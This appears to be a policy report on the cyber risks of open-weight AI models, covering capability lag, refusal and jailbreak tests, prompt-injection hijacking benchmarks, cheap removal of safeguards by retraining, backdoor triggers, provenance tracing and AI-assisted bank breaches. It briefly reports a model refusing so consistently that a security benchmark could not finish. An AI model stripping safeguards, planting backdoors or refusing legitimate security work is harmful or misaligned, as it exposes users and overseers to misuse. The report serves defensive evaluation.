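The lag behind closed-weight models probably shortened between 2025 and mid-2026, but there is no good evidence that it has shortened since. GLM-5.3 was about four months behind on ExploitBench, if Mythos Preview is the right comparison, and perhaps eight months behind in Irregular's long attacks. Barry combined several cyber benchmarks in November and put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. AISI's estimate of four to seven months for GLM-5.2 is similar, given how much the tests differ.

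Even a constant lag leaves defenders worse off when closed-weight models improve quickly, because open-weight models then improve just as quickly half a year later. Both AISI's study and the tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that open-weight models lag further behind in long attacks than in narrow tasks. If so, people who misuse them will for now have more success directing the work themselves than leaving the model to run a whole attack.

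Published government tests lag behind model releases. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and no government appears to have published a cyber assessment of it by early December. In Barry's comparison, GLM-5.3 was still the best open-weight model at hacking.

### Why a high score does not measure harm

Japan's institute warned that it ran V8 by itself, whereas a real browser surrounds V8 with other protections, including a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the computer. A model that takes control of V8 in the test has therefore not shown that it can break into someone's computer. The institute also warned that all 41 flaws were publicly known, so GLM-5.3 may have read about them in training. This is a serious concern because Irregular found evidence that the model relies on memorised code. The test therefore does not show that GLM-5.3 can find new flaws. Irregular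 had seen the same reliance in closed-weight models, so memorisation may distort comparisons between models less than it distorts the scores themselves.

The amount of harm also depends on the targets. The flaws in ExploitBench have fixes, so even a perfect exploit won't work against someone who has updated their browser. If a model's score doubles, successful attacks might not increase, or they might increase many times over if exploit writing was all that criminals lacked.

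In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe argues that most cybercrime is not limited by any one task, so a model that only wrote better exploits would change little. Criminals rely on specialists who sell access to networks, handle payments and trade in tools. Saxe worries more about a private AI agent that helps with many parts of the work, and he thinks GLM-5.2 was already good enough for that. If he is right, ExploitBench could understate the danger of a model that writes mediocre exploits but is cheap and useful for everything else.

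Low scores can also mislead, because users can give an open-weight model better tools and more attempts than the testers did. Japan's institute scored GLM-5.3 at only 3.8% before correcting its settings.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them. The organisations that Anthropic admitted to Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Organisations can get some of that ability from an open-weight model without needing a company to select them.

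Once a possible flaw is found, someone has to check it. When the developers of CyberGym, another security benchmark, used AI agents to look for new flaws, they got 759 crashes. People examined them and found that only nine were previously unknown vulnerabilities, or about one for every 84 crashes, according to noze's article *GLM-5.3*. Attackers have to do this checking too, but they can stop at the first flaw that works, while defenders have to keep going.

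Open-weight models are particularly useful to security teams whose code, logs and vulnerability reports cannot leave their own systems. These teams can use a model to review code, decide which reports to examine first and investigate incidents. But eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that a team running its own copy also has to control who uses it, keep logs and test it for weaknesses. A small organisation may not have the staff to do that properly.

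The published test results can help defenders too. Companies usually have more known flaws than they can fix at once, so they decide which to fix first using severity ratings, lists of flaws that criminals already exploit, and estimates of which ones criminals will exploit soon. None of these sources covers what a particular AI model can do with a flaw. Japan's institute proposes adding that information through a method called AI-MEVIS.

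If a new open-weight model succeeded on a task that earlier ones had failed, the company would first check the logs to see which flaw the model exploited, because a model can produce the expected result by exploiting a different one. The company would then check whether it runs the affected version of the software, whether outsiders can reach that software and whether the fix is installed. If necessary, it would move the flaw up its list of flaws to fix. A model's failure on a task would not be a reason to postpone a fix.

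The institute has not tested whether this method improves decisions. The idea is sensible, but ExploitBench covers only 41 flaws in one piece of software, and a company would need similar results for the other programs it uses. Governments could help by publishing results for each flaw as well as an overall score, at least for flaws that have had a fix available for some time.

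## Testing safeguards that users can remove

A model that can build working exploits is less dangerous if it refuses to build them for criminals, so public bodies also test how often models refuse harmful requests. But these tests measure the model as its developer published it, and anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. The House Homeland Security Committee put the cost of doing this to GLM-5.3 at "a few thousand dollars in compute". Users often don't have to do the retraining themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

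### What a refusal rate still measures

Most people never retrain a model. They use whatever version an app or hosting company offers, and a refusal test shows how easily they could misuse it. The test also helps a company compare models before building a customer chatbot on one.

CAISI calls its misuse results for GLM-5.2 "a lower bound" because it tried to get harmful answers through prompts alone. A determined attacker can use the same prompts and also change the weights. If a model complies with 10% of harmful requests in such a test, an attacker can expect help with at least that share, and possibly with all of them.

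A high compliance rate is therefore more informative than a low one. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of jailbroken requests in 2025, which showed that misusing the model took almost no effort. A rate of 5% would have shown only that misuse took some effort.

### CAISI's safeguard tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI ran five tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards and its resistance to hijacking:

| Test | Size | Result for GLM-5.2 |
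|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious cyber requests | 30 requests, with and without a jailbreak | Refused most of them |
| Building exploits | 10 ExploitBench tasks, up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Number not stated | Answered more than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models did |
| Hijacking with public attacks | 31 attacks, 4 malicious tasks, 3 ways of delivering them | Never hijacked |
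| Hijacking with attacks tailored to the model | 1 malicious task, 1 way of delivering it, 5 runs | Withstood more attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than American closed-weight ones |

The 30 cyber requests covered work such as planning an attack and evading common defences, and each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the most effective. Because the sample of requests is small, a model that refused all 30 could still have a true compliance rate of nearly 10% on similar requests.

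Other language models graded the answers for compliance. CAISI also measured how many relevant keywords each answer contained, because a jailbroken model may agree to help but give no useful information. With GLM-5.2, for example, the best jailbreak tended to make answers to cyber requests less detailed.

The ten exploit tasks gave a very different result, probably because they stated no malicious purpose. The model received a flawed program and instructions to exploit it, and kept working on the task. A sensible attacker would also leave out the purpose, and so wouldn't need to remove GLM-5.2's safeguards. These tasks are therefore a better guide to misuse than the 30 requests.

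It is less clear that the model should have refused. Security engineers build exploits to check whether a flaw is serious, and a model that always refused to help them would be of little use to defenders. Refusals also disrupted tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark, while GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks.

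CAISI's biology test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so a confident wrong answer would count against a model as much as a useful one. The American models' filters also helped their results.

### Hijacking is a different problem

Users' ability to remove safeguards matters less for hijacking, because the person running the model is the victim and has no reason to weaken its defenses. CAISI's hijacking results therefore apply to downloaded copies better than its refusal results do.

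In CAISI's private benchmark, HijackEval, an agent works in a simulated office where an email, calendar event or document contains hidden instructions. For each combination of model, malicious task and delivery method, CAISI picked the public attack that worked best on one set of scenarios, then measured its success on another set. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. This is reassuring about attackers who reuse public attacks, but the result may not extend to new ones, because a developer can train a model to resist known attacks.

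CAISI's second test is harder to prepare for, because an automated system searched for the attacks that worked best against each model. GLM-5.2 again did better than the other open-weight models, but the test included only one malicious task, so the evidence is weak. In its executive summary, CAISI describes the model as "potentially" more robust than other Chinese open-weight models. That fits the evidence better than the wording in a later section, where CAISI describes it as "probably" more robust than other open-weight models in general.

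A company can also weaken a safeguard by accident. Casper and colleagues note that even harmless further training, such as adapting a model to a company's own documents, can bring out harmful behaviour. A company that retrains GLM-5.2 should therefore repeat the hijacking tests on its own version.

### GLM-5.3's safeguards

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai said it had added several protections to GLM-5.3, including screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights.

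Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that did not require retraining the model. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, and Claude may have had filters that GLM-5.3 lacked, but an attacker choosing between the models would face the same difference.

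Users can also bypass the safeguards on closed-weight models. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro across many kinds of request.

### Measuring the worst case

A tester can remove a model's refusals, train it further in a dangerous field and measure how capable it becomes, instead of testing whether it refuses. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing gpt-oss. It argued in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a proper assessment of an open-weight release has to include the changes a malicious user could realistically make.

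OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. It first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model stayed about as good at other work. OpenAI then trained versions for biology and hacking.

The biology results show that refusals can be a misleading measure of what a model can do. On one set of written questions about creating biological threats, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat human experts, who scored about 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the retrained model on most of the company's biology tests. OpenAI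 had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

Extra training for hacking added little to the model's skill. The published model had never refused the hacking tests, so refusals were not hiding any ability. Most of its failures came from general faults such as poor time management and giving up too early. Without hints, the model failed every attempt at the simulated networks, before and after the extra training. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field.

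OpenAI had a commercial interest in releasing the model, though an outside organisation, SecureBio, worked with it on some of the biology tests. On those, the retrained model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI did not retrain the rival models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. But OpenAI also used fairly small training sets and simple scaffolds, and a real attacker might have got better results from gpt-oss.

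The hacking result may not hold for other models. Further training turned GLM-5.2's base model into the much more capable GLM-5.3, so CAISI's July score for GLM-5.2 was far below what the same base model could score with more training.

### Why governments have not followed

No government body appears to have published a worst-case study of a leading open-weight model. CAISI did not test GLM-5.2 with its trained safeguards removed, and UK AISI made no special elicitation effort in its 2026 comparison. UK AISI's researchers have carried out attacks on safeguards, but on small models made for research.

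Cost is one likely reason. Testing a single model on a budget like the one OpenAI assumed would take at least a tenth of the US centre's $10 million a year. GLM-5.2 is also several times larger than gpt-oss and would probably cost more to train. Removing only the refusals is much cheaper, and testers could do it for every leading model. They would learn the most in biology, where refusals can hide a model's knowledge. They would learn little about the hacking abilities of a model like GLM-5.2, which already carries out hacking tasks when asked.

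Testing also creates a risk, because a retrained model may be more harmful than anything available to the public, and nobody could recall it if the file were stolen. OpenAI did not release its altered versions and only outlined its methods, to avoid giving attackers instructions. A government could likewise publish the scores and the approximate cost of reaching them while keeping the training material secret. This would give defenders the information they need about how capable a modified model could be, without giving them the means to make one.

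### Safeguards meant to survive modification

Worst-case tests would matter less if developers could make safeguards that withstood further training, but so far they mostly can't. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and Tseng (2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine tampering methods. Some models had extra defences, which largely failed. The researchers tried many settings for each model and method, because a defence may stop an attack with one setting but not with another. They also checked that the altered models still worked properly, because a model that agrees to everything but writes nonsense is little use to an attacker.

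Refusal training is fragile because it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model. A developer can instead keep that knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by the research group EleutherAI and UK AISI, tested this approach by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch.

Their filter first searched each document for words linked to biological threats. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these words to need further checks. In one version, a small AI model then classified the flagged documents to determine which to remove. In a stricter version, the researchers removed all the flagged documents, which made up more than 8% of the data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the researchers saw no loss in the trained model's ability in unrelated subjects.

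The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text had limited success in teaching them the missing knowledge. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps, often fewer. Further training on harmless data didn't give the models the knowledge either.

That is a large improvement, but the attack still took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. The attacker in OpenAI's study could spend about ten thousand times as much. A larger model would cost more to retrain, but the experiment doesn't show that filtering would stop a well-funded group.

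A filtered model can still use information supplied in a prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included the relevant scientific summary, the filtered models answered questions about it well. A second defence, circuit breaking, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful topics, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers point out that someone who can find the text may not need the model much. This is less true of a long procedure that a novice needs explained than of a simple fact.

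OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. But gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that halving. Half a dataset is still a lot to learn from, which may explain the weaker result. Casper and colleagues think how the filtering is done matters, but developers rarely publish how much they removed, so outsiders can't easily compare results.

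Casper and colleagues, who include four researchers from UK AISI, list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing open-weight models. They conclude that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science, and less well for narrow topics or general habits such as toxic language. Whether it can work for hacking is an open question, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Filtering, the method with the best results, may therefore be least useful against hacking, the danger that governments test most often.

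They also claim less for tamper resistance than the term suggests. Enough retraining can undo any safeguard, so the aim is to make retraining too much work for most attackers. A tester should therefore report how much work it took to break a safeguard, rather than whether it broke.

### Hidden behaviours

A model may also contain a behaviour that its users would want to remove if they knew about it. A developer, or anyone who modifies a model before passing it on, could train it to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Casper and colleagues warn that open-weight models are more exposed because they often pass through many people or organisations, any of whom could add such a backdoor. The House committee notes that someone can adapt and rename a model and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

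Ordinary tests would probably miss such a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion possible sequences, so a tester who tried a million at random would have less than a one in 100 million chance of finding the trigger. The model could behave perfectly on every other prompt, so its benchmark scores would be normal.

The public evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in a leading open-weight model is weak. The flawed code that CrowdStrike got from DeepSeek on subjects sensitive to Beijing could be an accidental effect of training. The House committee finds only that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". Its report has a classified annex, so the committee may have seen more than it published.

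CAISI has orders to look for backdoors, but none of the benchmarks in its GLM-5.2 assessment is designed to find them. CrowdStrike's result suggests that a practical first step would be to give a model the same programming task many times, changing only the customer, country or political subject mentioned. This would catch behaviour tied to subjects a tester can guess, but not behaviour triggered by a secret phrase. A company therefore shouldn't give an agent broad access to its systems just because the model passed such a test.

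## Tracking use, copies and misuse after release

A company needs to know which model it is running before it can retest it for hijacking or backdoors. Governments can warn a model's users only if they know who those users are. Nobody keeps a complete record of who runs an open-weight model, so officials have to rely on partial data, most of it held by private companies.

| Signal | What it counts | What it misses | Who holds the data |
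|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for a model's files | Copies that people pass on privately, and whether anyone uses the model | Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face |
| Listed derivatives | Modified models whose makers upload them and name the original | Unpublished versions, and uploads that don't name the original | Model-sharing sites |
| Hosted traffic | Text or spending that passes through a service offering many models | Models that people run themselves, and customers who buy directly from a developer | Hosting and routing companies |
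| Company disclosures | Use that a company announces or admits when asked | Use that a company hides or doesn't know about, such as a model inside software it bought | The companies |
| Incident reports | Harm that someone noticed and reported | Harm that nobody noticed or reported | Victims, regulators and incident databases |
| Intelligence on attackers | Tools and models that investigators identify after an attack | Attackers who leave no sign of which model they used | Security firms, police and intelligence agencies |

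### Why downloads don't measure use

According to Hugging Face's documentation, the site counts a download whenever someone requests a particular small file, usually the one that describes the model's configuration. A request that checks the file without fetching it also counts. Hugging Face can't tell whether the person went on to use the model.

Suppose three users run the same model for a month:

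| User | Recorded downloads | People using the model |
|---|---|---|
| A developer whose automated test fetches the model 200 times a day | 6,000 | 1 |
| A company that downloads the model once and builds a chatbot on it | 1 | 2,000,000 |
| A hospital that gets a copy from a partner on a hard drive | 0 | 3,000 |

The developer accounts for 99.98% of the downloads but almost none of the use. If the developer changes the test to reuse a saved copy of the model, next month's count could fall from 6,001 to almost nothing, even if just as many people use the model.

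Very large differences in downloads are still informative. CAISI's finding that Kimi K2 Thinking had fewer than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss probably reflects a real difference in popularity. But the smaller version of gpt-oss runs on a good laptop, while Kimi K2 Thinking has about a trillion parameters and needs a server. A Kimi download is therefore more likely to serve many people, and download counts overstate the importance of small models.

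Hugging Face also lists the derivative models made from each original. The list is a good way to find popular derivatives for a public body to test, but it depends on uploaders naming the original model, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin can leave the name out. The number of derivatives is also a poor measure of variety, because many are the same model compressed in different ways.

### Traffic through hosting services

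OpenRouter, an American company, passes its customers' requests to many models. In August 2026, 60% of the tokens in requests it received from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026, *America Needs Homegrown Open-Weight Models*).

That figure almost certainly overstates the open-weight share of all American AI use. People choose a routing service because they want to switch between models, and someone who uses the ChatGPT app or buys directly from Anthropic doesn't appear in OpenRouter's records. But the records understate total open-weight use, because they leave out copies people run on their own machines.

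The measured market share of open-weight models also depends on the unit. If they cost a tenth as much per token as closed-weight models, 60% of the tokens would account for only 13% of the spending (6 ÷ 46). A government could therefore conclude that open-weight models were a minor part of the market or most of it, depending on whether it tracked spending or tokens. Neither unit gives the number of users, since a single coding agent can use as many tokens as thousands of people asking short questions.

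### The House inquiry

On November 20, 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They found that the models were "already widely used across the American economy" but that much of this use was hard to track. They warned that spending data from routing services could "drastically understate" their use, as Uren reports.

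The committees began in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they chose them and what contact they had with the developers, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). They later added the delivery company DoorDash to the inquiry. Over seven months, they reviewed the companies' documents and internal evaluations, received classified briefings, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, industry and academics.

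*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. This is good evidence that well-known companies use these models for real work, but it can't show how common the practice is, because the committees didn't choose the companies at random. In DoorDash's case, their letter cited a co-founder's public statements that the company used open-weight models to review code, according to Eastern Mirror's *American company faces China AI scrutiny*. An inquiry that starts from executives' public statements will miss companies that don't disclose which models they use. A random survey of businesses would give a better estimate, although some respondents wouldn't know which models their suppliers use.

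The inquiry also had an openly political purpose. The committees titled their announcement *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) and set out to judge whether American strategy gave companies a good alternative to cheap Chinese models. The report's foreword compares the models to telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later set up a $5 billion program to remove. The chairmen, both Republicans, had made up their minds by the day they announced the inquiry, when they said that Airbnb's and Anysphere's choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day", according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026).

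The inquiry's political purpose made its finding about tracking narrower than it needed to be, but didn't make it wrong. People can copy, rename and privately run gpt-oss or a Mistral model just as easily as a Chinese one. An inquiry into Chinese models alone could suggest that the problem is specific to Chinese models, when it comes from publishing weights.

HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test* reports that DoorDash, in response to the letter it received, said it supported American leadership in AI and would discuss the safe use of both American frontier models and open-weight systems with the committees. None of the three companies immediately answered Smalley's request for comment on the finished report. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies praised the report for explaining the risks of leaving the low-cost market to China.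 Uren agreed that the US should build its own open-weight models instead of only obstructing China's.

The sharpest criticism of such warnings came from Chinese state media, before the report was published. Gao and Huang (2026), in the Global Times article *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI*, accused Americans of trying to scare the world away from Chinese models with "fear, uncertainty and doubt", and predicted that this would hurt American innovation. The newspaper has an obvious interest in making that argument. Gao and Huang are right that heavy use of a model isn't evidence of harm, but a company still needs to know which models it runs, whatever country they come from.

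The committees put their proposals on this point under the heading "Know What Is Running". Of the report's 12 recommendations, the ones that best fit the heading are a standard for where models come from, an "AI bill of materials", and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. Agencies would also need to know which models are in use to enforce the proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

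### Tracing where a model came from

A bill of materials is a list of the parts in a product. For an AI product, it would name each model, its version and the model it was derived from. If testers found a weakness in GLM-5.3, a company could search its lists for products that contained that model.

The list's accuracy depends on the information that suppliers pass on. Suppose someone modifies GLM-5.3 and uploads it under a new name without mentioning the original. A software company builds a customer chatbot on the renamed model and sells it to a bank. The software company can honestly list the model under its new name, and the bank will find nothing when it searches the list for GLM-5.3.

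A supplier can add a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the model's file. Identical files have the same hash, so this works well for identifying exact copies. But changing a single weight or rounding the weights to save memory produces a different hash. To identify modified copies, investigators need methods that measure how similar two models are.

One such method is fingerprinting, which identifies a model by how it responds. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested this by sending prompts to pairs of models and checking whether their outputs were more alike than those of unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, the test caught 80–90% of the derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were derivatives. The method doesn't need the weights, so an investigator could use it on a chatbot through its ordinary interface.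 But the largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, while GLM-5.2 has 750 billion.

A fingerprint of this kind could also identify the wrong parent model. Developers sometimes train a model on another model's answers, a practice called distillation, and the House committees accuse Chinese developers of doing this with American models. The trained model may then respond like the American one without containing any of its weights.

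Comparing the weights directly avoids this problem. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights, even if they learned from the same text. Further training usually changes the weights only slightly, so a modified copy still clearly resembles the original. Someone can disguise the resemblance by reordering the units inside a layer and adjusting the connections to match. The model then works exactly as before, but a simple number-by-number comparison fails.

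In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) developed tests for both undisguised and disguised models. The tests for undisguised models identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 open-weight models, and they remained effective after a lot of further training. The test for disguised models compares the models' internal activity. It could identify which parts of Llama 3.1 8B were kept when Meta cut that model down to make Llama 3.2 3B, and it still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

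Comparing weights therefore seems to be the most reliable way to trace a modified model, but it requires the weights of both the original and the suspected copy. These are easy to get for models on a sharing site. A company that sells a chatbot normally keeps its modified weights private, so an investigator would need its cooperation or a legal power to demand them. To test a criminal's private copy, investigators would first have to seize the computer that holds it.

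### The state of monitoring practice

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is CAISI's main publication on monitoring AI in use. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops in spring 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It divides monitoring into six categories, including whether a system still works as intended and whether it is secure against attack and misuse.

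The publication is of limited help with open-weight models because it is about an organisation monitoring a system it runs, and it deliberately leaves out how widely people adopt AI models and how models spread. That is a reasonable limit for one document, but it means the US centre's guidance doesn't cover the questions the House committees were asking.

Workshop participants pointed out that, even within an organisation, managers may not know which AI services their staff use through personal accounts. They also said that there were no web standards for finding out which sites use AI or which models they use. Developers, hosts and the companies that build products each see only part of how models are used. They may be unable to combine their records, because activity logs can contain personal data that the law forbids them to share without consent.

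Incident reporting has similar problems. One participant complained that it was unclear where to report a model's bad behavior, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. The OECD, the Partnership on AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology each run a public database of AI incidents, but research cited by Rao and colleagues found that each uses its own criteria. Another participant said incidents were "so dependent on news coverage". If reporters become more interested in Chinese models, recorded incidents involving them could rise even if the number of attacks stays the same.

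These individual comments and published complaints don't show how often each problem occurs, but they are a useful list of what practitioners say they lack, though half of the eight authors had left NIST by publication in March 2026. NIST has since published practices for responding to incidents, but according to NIST's listing, they concern the training and evaluation of AI rather than what happens after release.

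### Attacks linked to open-weight models

When a model runs on a private machine, its developer can't read the conversation, so investigators usually have to start with the victim's logs. These show which computers connected and what they tried to do. They may also reveal the attack tool, because tools tend to send recognisable requests, but any of several models could have been directing it.

The best-known case is a series of breaches at South Korean financial firms, which came to light on September 30, 2026. By October 6, the attacks had affected at least seven institutions and exposed the data of at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). By October 14, the official count was 16 firms and about 100,000 records, according to *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park,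 2026). The stolen data included names, contact details and national registration numbers. Shinhan Bank had about 25,000 affected customers, KB Kookmin Bank had 119 and Hana Bank had 89.

*How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-developed tool that uses AI to look for weaknesses and plan how to break in. Security companies sell such tools for organisations to test their own defences. The security firm CrowdStrike then reported that the attacker had run ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. The attacker had also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's closed-weight Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026). CrowdStrike thought the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money, but nobody had identified the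 person or group.

The evidence linking the breaches to the published weights weakens at each step. Regulators confirmed the breaches, and investigators found traces linking ARTEX to at least some of them. The evidence that the DeepSeek model played a role comes mainly from CrowdStrike's analysis. The House committees call the case "an early warning", but they attribute their account to public reports, not their own investigation.

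Even if CrowdStrike is right about the model, the breaches may not have depended on open weights. The model's name doesn't show whether the attacker ran a downloaded copy or used DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have closed the account. The attacker also had access to a closed-weight model and might have succeeded without DeepSeek.

The targets' own weaknesses also mattered. South Korean regulators reviewed 555 financial firms and found security deficiencies at 130 (23%). President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now lets people without specialised skills hack easily. That may be true, but an attack alone doesn't show how skilled an unidentified attacker was.

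A case from July 2026 also involved both open and closed products. The security company Deepwatch described intrusions against government systems, supply chains and financial infrastructure in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan. The attackers used DeepSeek V4-Pro to plan and Claude Code to carry out commands. Analysts attributed the campaign with high confidence to suspected Chinese state operators. The case links an open-weight model to a real attack, but it is weak evidence about marginal risk, since a state has its own experts and could get a capable model in other ways.

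Two cases can't show how much open-weight models add to cybercrime as a whole. To find out, investigators would need to record for each attack which model the attacker used and whether it ran on a private machine, on a hosting service or through a stolen account. Hosting companies and model providers hold some of that information and could share it with investigators without publishing customers' conversations.

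## Using tests of released models to warn about later ones

Investigators find out which model an attacker used only after the attack, if at all. To prepare earlier, defenders need some idea of what future models will be able to do, which they have to extrapolate from tests of existing models.

Officials can test a closed-weight model and expect open-weight models to match it some months later. They can test an open-weight model and predict what the same developer will publish next. Or they can predict what a published model will become after other people train it further. Events in 2026 provide a rough check on each kind of prediction.

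### From closed-weight models to open-weight ones

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and withheld it from general release, according to Chmura's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (2026). By UK AISI's figure of a four-to-seven-month lag, an open-weight model of similar hacking ability would appear between August 7 and November 7. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and published the weights about two weeks later, 143 days after Anthropic's announcement.

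GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview were close at building exploits, according to Anthropic figures given in the web host Donweb's article *GLM-5.3*. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. On 100 tasks from a private Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

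Memorised answers may have helped GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, because the software flaws it uses are public. But in another Anthropic test, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that read visitors' files. This took a day and less than an hour of a human expert's attention.

However, nobody had published the forecast. AISI had written that its result was "not predictive" of whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The window above applies AISI's lag in hindsight, and other published lags would have given less accurate dates. The six to ten months that AISI measured in 2025 would have opened the window on October 7, almost six weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out. The eight months reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according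 to CAISI evaluation* would have given December 7.

The match also depends on which skill is compared. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the best American models, according to Donweb, while Barry put it six to seven months behind. If Barry counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model was at a level closed-weight models had reached by January or February, before Mythos Preview. In Irregular's long simulated attacks, which Pogorelec describes, it was about eight months behind. August was therefore about right for building exploits but too early for long attacks. If that eight-month lag holds, an open-weight model should match Mythos Preview at long attacks around December 2026.

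Even so, this loose forecast was more useful than the latest test of an open-weight model. On July 23, UK AISI and CAISI reported that Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the leading closed-weight models. A defender who followed only open-weight scores would have seen little reason to hurry, but 22 days later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

In the same assessment, NIST reported that four publicly released closed-weight models had already completed The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network. This is a better clue, because a skill that several models share is probably closer to spreading than one that a single company has just demonstrated.

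### From one release to the next

GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, the product of the first and largest stage of training, and differ only in their later training. Z.ai announced them 59 days apart and reports these scores on its *GLM-5.3* page:

| Benchmark | What it measures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Finding known vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench | Building exploits for flaws in V8 | 24.4% | 54.4% |
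| ExploitGym, 2-hour limit | Building exploits, 869 tasks | 29 tasks | 105 tasks |
| ExploitGym, 6-hour limit | Building exploits, 869 tasks | 39 tasks | 130 tasks |
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Difficult academic questions | 54.7% | 62.5% |

GLM-5.3 solved more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks as GLM-5.2. Its improvement on CyberGym looked modest because GLM-5.2 already solved more than three quarters of that test, leaving little room for a higher score. Testers who want early warning therefore need at least one benchmark that current open-weight models mostly fail.

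It is hard to say whether anyone could have used GLM-5.2 alone to predict the jump. Z.ai calls the hacking skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than the company expected. But Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise cyber tasks. Both accounts could be true, since a developer may train a model to find flaws and then be surprised at how well it exploits them.

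The source of the hacking skill matters for forecasting. If it came mainly from deliberate training, officials could look for signs that a developer is training its models to hack. If it came with general improvement at long programming tasks, any much better coding model could also turn out to be unexpectedly good at hacking.

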